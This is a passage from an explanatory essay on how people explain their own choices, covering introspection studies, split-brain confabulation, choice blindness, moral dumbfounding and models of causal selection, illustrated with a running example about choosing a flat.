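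In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies of this kind, most of them with clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from test scores, or stockbrokers who assessed shares. They concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgements, because every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between stated and inferred weights. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement. They called this nearly the only evidence they could find that people can report such influences at all, but they didn't think it showed introspection. Psychologists and stockbrokers learn explicit rules about which factors should matter, so they could state their weights before making any judgements. Nisbett and Wilson suggested checking whether a stockbroker's report about himself predicts his weights any better than his description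 of the stockbroker next door does.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, describe the results of research on this question as mixed, citing Reilly and Doherty's *The Assessment of Self-Insight in Judgment Policies* (1992) as part of that research. They also criticise the studies of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs all the factors and adds them together. People often use simpler rules, and if researchers fit the wrong kind of rule to someone's choices, an accurate report can look inaccurate.

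### Morris and colleagues' experiments

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 participants after exclusions. In three of them, 723 people made choices and then reported how they had made them. Each person made 100 choices, each between two options described in a table by nine attributes. In two of the studies, the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third, they were real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

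The standard model gives each option a value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is how the option scores on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight the person gives to that attribute, from −1 to 1. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the option with the higher value. Morris and colleagues also fitted models with three shortcuts: using only one attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Together these made six possible methods.

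The methods can lead to different choices. Suppose home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who weights size at 0.75 and the kitchen at 0.20 values A at 0.715 and B at 0.555, and will tend to choose A. Someone who weights both at 1 values A at 1.1 and B at 1.4, and will tend to choose B. From 100 of a person's choices, a computer can estimate which method and weights fit that person best. Morris and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose methods they knew. The estimates were right about the shortcuts for more than 80% of them and matched their weights almost perfectly.

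Participants then rated how much they had cared about each of the nine attributes and said whether they had used each shortcut. Morris and colleagues found that the correlation between each person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Participants reported their method less accurately. Between 35% and 47% identified all of it correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

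About half the participants in the home studies used only a single attribute. Most of them correctly named it, which gave them a perfect correlation and raised the averages. Without these participants, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People could also do more than identify the attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues counted only each person's three most important attributes, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. The modest figure for films suggests that people who knew roughly what mattered to them in a film often couldn't say how much.

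In the other two studies, Morris and colleagues made the kind of comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Each of 421 observers watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant and had to press the same buttons. They then reported how they thought that person had chosen, and earned more money for more accurate answers. The people who made the choices received no such bonus but were still more accurate. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers averaged about 0.63 and 0.32.

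This is a harder test than the one with the job application, because the observers had seen every choice rather than just a summary of the situation. It is therefore good evidence that people knew something about their own choices that they hadn't learned from their behaviour or from common theories. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely source but don't claim to have proved it. Participants might have remembered earlier choices between homes, or had theories about their own tastes that a stranger wouldn't share. Two findings count against these explanations. People with more experience of such choices weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched.

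Nisbett and Wilson could still have classified some of this as knowledge of content. Someone who decides at the start to take the bigger home every time has formed an intention, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that people know their own intentions. But this makes little difference to a self-explanation, because if the intention did guide the choices, reporting it tells the listener how the person decided.

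The results surprised specialists too. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. But the scientists predicted that 36% of people would report their whole method correctly, and the results were 35% and 36%. Researchers have since run a version of the weights experiment on language models.

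### What people could report, and what nobody asked them

If half the participants chose a home by one attribute, those participants, like the bank with its income threshold, could describe their rule in a few words and leave out almost nothing that mattered among the attributes the experimenters varied. This counts against the idea that people's explanations must always omit most of what mattered, but we can't infer from it how people choose real homes. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that making 100 low-stakes choices in a row may have pushed people towards simple rules, and that people may be less aware of attributes that don't appear in a table. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well.

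The study also tested only the nine attributes that the experimenters listed, and participants saw the list again when they made their reports. Before that, they described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues didn't analyse those answers in the paper. So the results show how well people can rate a factor when someone asks about it, but not whether they would mention it in answer to an open question, like the one Ana's friend asked about why she took the flat.

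The results also don't show whether people notice influences such as position. The experimenters put the two homes in random order and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time, and the models had no term for position. A slight preference for the home on the left would have made someone's choices slightly less consistent but hardly changed the fitted weights. That person could have scored a perfect 1 for their report without knowing about the preference.

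So Morris and colleagues' findings and those of the stockings experiment can both be right, since they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment that would combine the two. Researchers would add subtle visual cues, which earlier research found can change how people choose between options with several attributes. They would not tell people what effect to expect, and would then ask them how their way of choosing had changed. Accurate reports would be hard to explain without introspection.

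## What does it show when people explain choices they never made?

Ana could complete her answer about the flat by adding the influences she left out. Adding influences usually can't fix a confabulated answer, because that answer names a cause that played no part in the decision.

Bortolotti points out that a confabulated explanation can be true by luck, but most of those that researchers have described are false. It is hard to show that an explanation is false, because for most decisions nobody knows whether the stated reason was the real one. Researchers have therefore looked for unusual situations in which they control what a person saw or thinks they chose.

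### Split-brain patients

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves, or hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech and the right hand, and receives what a person sees to the right of the point they are looking at. The right hemisphere controls the left hand and receives what they see to the left. After the operation, an experimenter can flash a picture to one side so that only one hemisphere receives it.

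In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient called P.S. They showed a snow scene to his right hemisphere and a chicken claw to his left, then asked him to point to related pictures. According to *Creative brains*, his left hand pointed to a shovel, which goes with snow, and his right hand pointed to a chicken. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when they asked him why, he began "Oh, that's simple" and explained both choices, rather than saying he didn't know about the shovel. He said the claw went with the chicken and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop.

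An onlooker who had seen the claw but not the snow might well have guessed the same thing. P.S. apparently explained his left hand's behaviour the way Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their own, by finding a plausible cause. He did so fluently and showed no sign of guessing. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of behaviour by connecting whatever pieces of information it has.

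However, *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) reports that P.S.'s right hemisphere had more language than that of any other split-brain patient. It couldn't produce speech, but he could use it to spell answers with Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. The researchers asked him questions aloud with the key word missing, and flashed that word to his right hemisphere. When they asked in this way which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race". When they asked him aloud shortly afterwards, he said he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and his co-authors warned that although such observations show what can exist in a brain, they don't show what normally does.

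The separation between the hemispheres isn't total either. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of another patient, notes growing evidence that split-brain patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their field of view. Patients who lack insight into their actions also don't always produce a neat story to explain them. In a demonstration described in *Split-Brain*, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and his comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

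The shovel test is good evidence that a person can give a fluent, sincere reason for an action without the information that guided it. But P.S. lacked that information because a surgeon had cut the fibres that would have carried it. Most people still have those fibres, so the test doesn't show how often they explain their actions without such information.

### Swapped faces

Researchers can create a similar situation in people with intact brains by secretly switching the choice they are asked to explain. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people 15 pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. They then presented the chosen photograph again and asked for reasons, but for three of the pairs they used a card trick to present the rejected photograph instead. *Memory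 impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports that participants detected only 13% of these swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they went on to justify a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and his co-authors called this effect choice blindness.

Some of these justifications must be false. If the rejected woman wears earrings and the chosen one doesn't, "I liked her earrings" can't be the reason for the choice. But a vaguer reason, such as "she looks friendly", might fit both faces, and might even be the real reason for the original choice. So although people are looking at the wrong photograph after a swap, some of what they say about their choice may still be true.

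Johansson and colleagues also compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones, and found no significant differences in content. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that Johansson's group therefore suggested people confabulate about their actual choices too. The comparison doesn't establish this. In both cases people are describing the face in front of them, so we would expect them to say similar things. "She has kind eyes" could be an accurate explanation from someone who chose that face and a false one from someone who rejected it. The comparison does suggest that a listener can't tell the two kinds of explanation apart by their wording.

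Taya and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. They swapped five faces per person, and participants pointed out 27 of the 160 swaps, or 17%, when they typed their explanations. Afterwards the researchers asked whether there had been any problems with the task, and the share of participants who had mentioned a swap at some point rose from 37.5% to 75%. Everyone had seen swaps, but the researchers then said that only one of two groups had, and 81% of participants thought they had been in that group. Some of these later answers may have been guesses, but they raise the possibility that people notice more than they say.

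People also don't seem to lose their original opinion when they accept a false one. Sagana and colleagues asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a scale from 1 to 10. They then changed three of each person's ratings by three points, showed people some of their ratings, including the changed ones, and asked for reasons. Participants detected about 41% of the changes. Later, the researchers revealed that they had changed some ratings and asked people to recall the originals. People gave the changed rating in only 2.7% of these cases and came within one point of their original rating in 84.5%. They may have judged the faces again instead of remembering their ratings, but either way their original opinions had largely survived, even after many of them had explained a different one.

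### When people accept the wrong answer

Before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tested whether people could be fooled about their own political answers (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). In the streets of Buenos Aires, trained magicians posing as researchers gave 56 people a questionnaire and secretly switched it for one with some of the answers reversed. When asked to justify 131 of the reversed answers, participants noticed something wrong with 53 (40%). They thought they had made these mistakes themselves, and nobody suspected a trick.

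In a much larger online version of the experiment, 3,106 people completed a survey in which they rated their agreement with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The software later showed most participants four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. People didn't ask to change 55% of the 4,848 altered answers. They did ask to change about 7% of the unaltered answers, so a few of the apparent detections may have been changes of mind.

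People corrected only about a quarter of the altered answers on which their original opinion had been weak, but the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for their strongest opinions. The design may have exaggerated this difference, because accepting an altered answer was a smaller reversal when the original opinion was weak. The software changed every answer above 50 to 40, so an answer of 52 moved by only 12 points, while an answer of 100 moved by 60.

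The online participants also never had to give reasons. They rated their confidence in each answer and said whether they wanted to change it. The large online experiment therefore measured how often people accept an answer they didn't give, and only the small street experiment collected explanations. Neither the false answers nor a false summary of which candidate people favoured changed how they meant to vote in either experiment.

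Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, studied when people accept a false account of their choice. Thirty people watched a face and a spiral overlapping on a screen and chose which one to focus on. A computer inferred the choice from electrical activity recorded at the scalp, then displayed an image of the object they had supposedly chosen. In a quarter of the trials, it was programmed to show the other one. Participants knew this could happen. They then reported which object they had focused on and how confident they were.

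Their reports matched the recordings 71% of the time after honest feedback and 57% after false feedback. After honest feedback, confident reports were more accurate than unconfident ones, as is normal. After false feedback, confident reports were less accurate, matching the recordings 46% of the time, compared with 66% for unconfident ones. People were most likely to go along with false feedback, and to do so confidently, when the recordings favoured one object only weakly and inconsistently. Rebouillat and colleagues concluded that people combine what they know of their own choice with outside cues, and rely on the cues more when the internal evidence is poor.

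Mistakes by the computer complicate these results. In a training phase, when the researchers told people where to focus, it identified the right object only 78% of the time. When it was wrong and then deliberately showed the opposite object, the "false" feedback was true. A participant who confidently agreed with it would have been right, but would have counted as confabulating. Such errors could produce some of the reversed link between confidence and accuracy even in people who knew what they had chosen, though Rebouillat and colleagues checked that the strength of the internal evidence was about the same whether the computer was right or wrong. The gap between 71% and 57% is more reliable, because the researchers had fixed in advance which trials would have false feedback. Even so, participants reported only what they had focused on, not why.

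### Did people notice the swaps after all?

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) suspected that people in choice blindness experiments often notice the switch but keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. In eight trials per person, the computer then showed the rejected photograph instead of the chosen one for five seconds before asking for reasons. A camera measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

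Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, Grassi and colleagues explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. Participants picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't pointed out earlier, and rarely picked pairs that the computer hadn't swapped. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of those ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. If they knew they hadn't picked that picture, they were playing along with what looked like the task rather than confabulating. Other participants thought they had pressed the wrong key.

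The second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original material, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants mentioned 60% of the swaps at the time, but later picked out only 29% of the rest. However, strangers' faces are hard to remember, and participants later picked out only 53% of the swaps they had mentioned. If they forgot the swaps they had noticed but not mentioned at a similar rate, they had noticed roughly half of the unmentioned swaps. Grassi and colleagues pool the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of all unmentioned swaps.

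They call their evidence of silent detection conclusive, which seems too strong. Someone looking at the sheet may remember choosing one picture and discussing the other, and only then realise there had been a swap. Wider pupils show that a person's brain responded differently to the swap, but not that the person was aware of it. Rieznik and colleagues found something similar in their online survey, where people who accepted an altered answer rated their confidence in it at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for unaltered answers at about the same point on the scale. Rieznik and colleagues called this "unconscious detection", but Grassi and colleagues would probably suspect that some of these people had doubts and said nothing.

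Silent detection probably doesn't account for all apparent choice blindness. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks, where a person who trusts their memory has to doubt their own eyes. Even if people did notice 65.5% of the unmentioned swaps in the original experiment, they would still have missed about 30% of all the swaps.

The fact that people sometimes give sincere reasons for a choice they didn't make doesn't show that they explain their ordinary choices in the same way. In these experiments, researchers plant false evidence about what a person chose, and the person gives it more weight than their own memory or preference. In an ordinary choice, the evidence and the memory agree. To find out how good ordinary explanations are, researchers have to study choices that nobody has tampered with. Morris and colleagues did this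 and found that people described their own choices better than observers could.

### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that people often explain their moral judgements after the fact. In his best-known scenario, a brother and sister on holiday from college decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. As Bortolotti describes the study, most people said this was wrong but struggled to say why. Some said the siblings might have a baby or damage their relationship, although the story rules out both. Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for sticking to a judgement without being able to give reasons for it. He thought a quick feeling of disgust had caused the judgement.

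Dumbfounding isn't confabulation, because someone who says "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong" has admitted ignorance, which P.S. did not do. But the reasons people give before that point may be confabulations.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that these reasons may be genuine. Many of their participants didn't believe that the siblings' act was as harmless as the story claimed. If a reader thinks such a relationship is likely to do damage, whatever the story says, "it will hurt them" may be their actual reason for objecting. Other participants thought incest was wrong in itself. Once the researchers set aside everyone who accepted either reason, hardly any dumbfounded participants remained. Bortolotti similarly objects that someone may condemn incest because it breaks a moral rule and see no need to explain further.

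McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, replied that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that a person's judgement is based on it. People readily tick a box next to a sensible reason, so McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people came up with the reason themselves and applied it consistently to other cases. Few people did all of this when the reason was harm, and dumbfounding reappeared. The test is reasonable but demanding, because people can be moved by a reason and still apply it inconsistently, or fail to put it into words until someone else does.

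Bortolotti supports Haidt with experiments by Schnall and colleagues, in which a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgements harsher without their realising it. A meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin (2015) found that the effect of irrelevant disgust was small on average and might disappear after correcting for publication bias. Even a solid effect would mainly show that people leave out something that affected how harshly they judged, and they could still be right about why they objected at all.

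### Reasons and causes

The philosopher Constantine Sandis thinks psychologists find too much confabulation because they confuse a person's reasons with the other causes of their behaviour. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* (2015), he argues that people often correctly state the considerations they acted on, while having little idea why those considerations appealed to them. Ana might say that she took the flat because it was bright. It seemed bright partly because she had just seen a dark one, but that wasn't her reason for taking it. If her friend is asking for her reason, "it was bright" is a correct answer.

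This works well for the nylon stockings, if position made one pair look better and people chose it for its looks. It helps less with a swapped face. When someone praises earrings that only the rejected woman wore, the earrings can't have been either their reason for the choice or its cause. The swaps also challenge Bortolotti's claim, made in defence of self-knowledge, that people who confabulate still know what they chose and are only wrong about how they came to choose it. This is true of the shoppers, but people who miss a swap are wrong, at least for a moment, about what they chose.

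### Can confabulation be useful?

Bortolotti accepts that confabulation has drawbacks. For example, a shopper who wrongly says she chose her stockings for their brightness may come to believe that they really are the brightest. The harm is smaller if the invented reason fits the facts, as when someone picks a nightgown because of its position but says she chose it for its softness, and the nightgown really is the softest.

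But she thinks confabulation also helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent. People who see themselves this way tend to persevere more and learn from their failures. "I chose it because it was on the right" would be more accurate but would hardly have that effect. Much of her evidence comes from people with dementia or amnesia, for whom telling inaccurate stories about their lives can be a way to keep talking to others instead of withdrawing. Other people can then correct some of what they say. She extends the argument to healthy people by analogy, but a shopper has far less to lose by saying "I don't know".

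Fiery Cushman (2020) goes further in *Rationalization is rational*, calling rationalisation a "useful fiction" because it misdescribes how the person decided but can improve later decisions. Instinct, habit and social norms guide behaviour alongside reasoning about beliefs and desires, and they often contain useful information because evolution, experience or culture has shaped them. When people rationalise, they ask which beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, then adopt them. Suppose Ana turns down a flat above a bar because of a vague unease, and later explains that the noise would have kept her awake. She hadn't thought about noise at the time, but years of bad nights may have produced the unease. Her explanation gives her a true belief that she can use in her next search.

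His argument depends on the behaviour carrying information. A preference for whatever is on the right probably doesn't carry much, and a choice that an experimenter has swapped carries none about the person who explains it. People may adopt the invented preference anyway. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, participants rated all the faces after making their choices. On average they still preferred the faces they had chosen, but this preference was weaker when the computer had swapped the faces and stronger when participants had explained their real choice. About two weeks later, these differences had disappeared.

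In replies published with Cushman's paper, several commentators accept that rationalisation is useful but disagree about how. Neil Levy thinks its main benefit is social, because stating reasons lets other people learn from a practice and cooperate. Jake Quilty-Dunn thinks it protects people's view of themselves as competent and moral, and so keeps them motivated. On either view, an explanation could be useful without being true.

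In *Rationalization is rare, reasoning is pervasive*, Dahl and Waltzer argue that rationalisation is uncommon and mostly occurs when people choose between similar options. Much of the research on choice blindness fits this. In Grassi and colleagues' second experiment, people were less likely to point out a swap when the two faces were about equally attractive. The same paper cites a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and detected about 85% of the swaps. But close choices are common, and they are often the ones people have to explain. Nobody needs to ask why Ana turned down the dark flat, but her friend might well ask why she took the third flat rather than the fourth.

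## How do people choose which causes to mention?

People in the choice blindness experiments were often wrong about what they had chosen, but people also leave out causes when they know what they chose and why. Suppose Ana, unlike in the original story, did compare rents and would never have signed for a flat she couldn't afford. When her friend asks why she took the flat, she may say only that it's quiet, even though she would readily agree that the rent mattered if the friend asked about it.

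Psychologists and philosophers use the term causal selection for the way a person picks one or a few of many causes to mention. In the usual example, people say a spark caused a fire, though most of them know that fires also need oxygen. The philosopher Rebecca Schweder observes that everyday explanations often mention just one cause even when several were responsible. In 1843, John Stuart Mill called the way people choose that cause "capricious". Cheng and Novick (1991) contrast his view with that of the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who thought people select causes sensibly and systematically.

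### The contrast in the question

The right answer to a why-question can depend on who is asking. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton borrows an example from Hart and Honoré. An Indian peasant explains a famine by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food may explain why there is one in India rather than in other countries. He calls whatever comes after "rather than" the foil.

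On Lipton's account, a cause typically explains a contrast if it was present in the actual case and nothing corresponding to it was present in the foil. Untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, but only if Jones didn't have syphilis too. David Lewis had proposed instead that the explaining cause must be one that wouldn't have caused the foil if the foil had happened. Lewis's example was that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash had invited him. Lipton objects that this answer would satisfy Lewis's rule even if Oxford had invited him as well, since an invitation from Monash wouldn't have caused him to go to Oxford.

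Ana's friend could have several alternatives in mind. If the friend means "rather than the dark flat you saw just before", Ana should mention the light. If the friend means the fourth flat, and it was just as bright and quiet but an hour from the office, she should mention the short walk. Germund Hesslow argued similarly in 1988 that people select the causes that distinguish a case from whatever they are comparing it with. An influence that all four flats shared, such as a rent Ana could afford, doesn't distinguish any of them from the others, even though she would have turned down any flat without it.

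People who ask why something happened rarely state the foil, so the person answering has to guess it. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, gives the example of asking why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan. If the implicit question is why it bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the answer might be that in 1945 it didn't fear nuclear retaliation from its enemy's allies. That answer would be of little use to someone who wanted to know why the United States didn't invade Japan instead.

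Knowing the foil often isn't enough to pick out a single cause. Lipton acknowledges that in real life what happened and the foil seldom have only one causal difference, and he leaves open what an explanation requires when there are several. The third and fourth flats might differ in rent, size and view as well as distance from the office, and Ana still has to choose which of these differences to mention.

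### What the listener already knows

Hilton argues that explanations follow the ordinary rules of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. An explanation should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. A friend who knows that Ana is on a tight budget learns nothing from hearing that she could afford the flat, but someone who has just moved to the city and doesn't know what Ana earns might learn a lot. Ana can therefore give them different explanations of the same decision without changing her mind about what caused it.

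*Attribution in conversational context* describes experiments on whether people adjust their explanations to what the person asking already knows. One experiment also compared people who closely monitor the impression they make with people who don't. Earlier work had predicted that the first group would adjust their explanations more, but they were no more likely to, and if anything less likely. This is a small piece of evidence that people don't adjust their explanations mainly to make a good impression.

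The rule about information only explains why someone would leave out causes the listener already knows or can guess. The friend couldn't have guessed that Ana saw a dark, damp flat just before this one. If Ana knew this had affected her, and the friend wanted to know everything that had, the rule doesn't explain why she left it out.

### Abnormal causes

Hart and Honoré thought that people select causes that are abnormal. If a machine breaks down because a part was faulty, people blame the part and not gravity, although the breakdown may have depended on both. Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe developed this idea in *Cause and Norm* (2009). They counted something as abnormal if it was statistically unusual, broke a moral rule, or wasn't working as it should. They argued that people tend to imagine the abnormal thing replaced by a normal one, and that this is useful because it directs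 attention to what someone could sensibly change.

Dean McHugh's *Causal selection and causal decision theory* (2024) describes a well-known case involving a moral rule. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, and she has repeatedly emailed everyone reminders. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pen. Knobe and Fraser (2008) found that people tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant did. Yet each had taken one pen, and if either hadn't, the receptionist could have written down the message. In another version, professors may take pens too, so nobody breaks a rule.

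Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?* that this doesn't show that what causes what depends partly on whom we want to blame, because singling out one cause is only one kind of causal judgement. People can blame the professor and still accept that the missing pens had two causes. But a listener who hears only "the professor took a pen" can't tell whether the assistant took one too.

### Reasons and their background

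In *How People Explain Behavior* (1999), the psychologist Bertram Malle distinguished a person's reasons for an intentional action from the causal history of those reasons. Reasons are the beliefs and desires the person acted on, such as Ana's wish for a quiet home. Their causal history is whatever gave rise to them, such as a childhood beside a motorway, or personality, mood and culture. Malle found that people mostly explain intentional actions by giving reasons rather than causal history. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007) found that people gave relatively more reasons and less causal history when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's.

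We should therefore expect self-explanations to omit a lot of background, whether or not people have access to it. The dark flat was part of the background to Ana's decision. If her friend was only asking for her reasons, as Sandis would suggest, Ana might not have mentioned it even if she had known exactly how it affected her.

A habit of giving reasons can explain why people don't volunteer a background cause, but not why almost all the shoppers in the stockings experiment denied one when asked.

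### Quillien's model

Quillien (2020), in *When do we think that X caused Y?*, offers a formula for how strongly people will regard something as the cause of an outcome. It relies on the idea that people imagine other ways things could have gone, with likely alternatives coming to mind more often than unlikely ones. In each imagined case, one changes the candidate cause C and sees whether the outcome E changes as well. The score is

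strength of C = average of (ΔE / ΔC) × (σ_C / σ_E)

ΔE and ΔC are the changes in the outcome and the cause, and σ is a standard deviation, which measures how much something varies across the imagined cases. Dividing one standard deviation by the other makes the score independent of the units. If nothing else influences both C and E, and E doesn't influence C, the score is the correlation between C and E. A cause therefore scores highly if the outcome usually occurs with it and rarely occurs without it.

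Suppose Ana takes a flat only if it is both affordable and quiet. In her city, 90% of flats are affordable and 10% are quiet, and the two are independent. Out of 1,000 flats, 900 are affordable, 100 are quiet, and 90 are both, so she would take those 90. Making an unaffordable flat affordable changes her decision only if it is also quiet, which is true of 10% of flats. Making a noisy flat quiet changes her decision if it is affordable, which is true of 90%. Each feature has a standard deviation of 0.30 and the decision has one of 0.286, so the scores are:

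| Feature | Share of flats that have it | How often changing it changes the decision | Score | Score if either feature were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.94 |
| Quiet | 10% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.10 |

The model predicts that Ana will say she took the flat because it was quiet, even though she knows she also needed it to be affordable. Quillien thinks selecting causes this way is useful because it identifies those that would bring about the outcome in many different circumstances. If the friend wants to find Ana another flat, "look for a quiet one" is more useful than "look for an affordable one", because most flats are affordable anyway.

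The last column shows the scores if Ana would take any flat that was either affordable or quiet. The scores swap, so the model predicts that she will mention the common feature instead of the rare one. Quillien and Barlev (2022), in *Causal Judgment in the Wild*, describe the same pattern with a student called Bob, who finds history easy and mathematics hard. People tend to say that he graduated because he passed mathematics if he had to pass both, but because he passed history if passing either was enough. So if Ana mentions that the flat was quiet, this suggests to a listener who knows that quiet flats are rare that she also needed something else, because under an "either" rule she would not have been expected to mention quiet.

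But the scores don't measure how much Ana cares about each feature. Her rule treats both features the same way, and the scores differ only because of the housing market. In a suburb where 90% of flats were quiet and 10% were affordable, she would follow the same rule but say "it's affordable". A friend who took her first answer to mean that quiet was her top priority might send her quiet flats she couldn't pay for.

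### Testing the model

Quillien tested the formula on data from a casino game that Adam Morris and colleagues studied in 2019. A player called Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. In one version he wins a dollar only if the first ball is green and the second is blue, and in the other either is enough. Participants rated how much drawing the green ball had caused him to win. They gave rare green balls higher ratings than common ones when Joe needed both colours, and lower ratings when he needed only one. A version of Quillien's model that weighs the two draws against each other fitted the ratings better than any rival model when Joe needed both colours, but did no better than three rivals when he needed only one.

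Real events have far more causes than this game. After Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, Quillien and Barlev showed 207 Americans a map of the results. For each of the 26 states Biden had won, participants rated how much they agreed that he won the presidency because he won that state. The researchers used tens of thousands of simulated elections from forecasts by FiveThirtyEight and The Economist as a stand-in for the alternatives people might imagine.

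The model's scores correlated at 0.77 with the average ratings, whichever forecast the researchers used. The scores of a rival model, based only on how close each state came to being decisive, correlated at 0.36. Those of another, based on whether a state was necessary and sufficient for victory, correlated at about 0.6, though the researchers could calculate them for only some of the states. Politics made little difference to how people ranked the states. The average ratings of Biden voters and Trump voters correlated at 0.97, even though Trump voters gave lower ratings overall.

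People rated Georgia and Arizona above California, which has the most electoral votes. The model predicts this because Biden was almost certain to win California, so he lost it in few simulations. Georgia has only 16 electoral votes, but FiveThirtyEight gave him just a 58% chance of winning there. But California was the only state Biden couldn't have won without. If he had lost only Georgia, he would still have become president, so in the counterfactual sense California influenced the result and Georgia didn't. Besides leaving out necessary causes, then, people may prefer a cause that wasn't necessary, which a test that changes one factor at a time would count as a mistake.

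Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, found the same preference for unlikely causes in a simpler game. A player drew one ball from each of four urns and needed at least three coloured balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten was coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten were. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single one was necessary for the win. The 37 participants rated the draws as causes of the win on a scale from 1 to 9, giving the unlikely draws an average of 6.45 and the likely ones 5.35. All of them had played the game and correctly answered questions about its rules, so they knew that every coloured ball was worth one point. The average for the likely draws was still above the middle of the scale, so participants didn't deny that those draws had helped.

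According to the same paper, people mostly imagine alternatives close to what actually happened. In the revised model, each feature keeps its actual value with probability *s* and otherwise varies as usual. The best fit to three of the paper's experiments was *s* = 0.73. With that value, Ana's scores become about 0.28 for affordable and 0.95 for quiet, so she would still mention quiet.

Two of those experiments support this change. The player drew from three urns, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls were coloured, and needed two coloured balls to win. When all three draws produced a coloured ball, participants rated the 50% urn as the most important cause, at 6.52. When the draw from the 95% urn failed, they rated the 5% urn at 7.65 and the 50% urn at 6.36. The rules and odds were the same in both cases, and only the results of the draws differed. In a third experiment, with differently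 coloured balls, a rival model based on necessity and sufficiency fitted the average ratings slightly better.

The models predict average judgements better than individual ones. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones affect each other in mice, then asked them to what extent one hormone was present because of another. The best models' predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the average ratings, but on average at only 0.73 with each student's ratings. When all four hormones were present, the models also underestimated how much credit students gave to a hormone with only an indirect effect. In the election study, the typical correlation for a single participant was 0.55.

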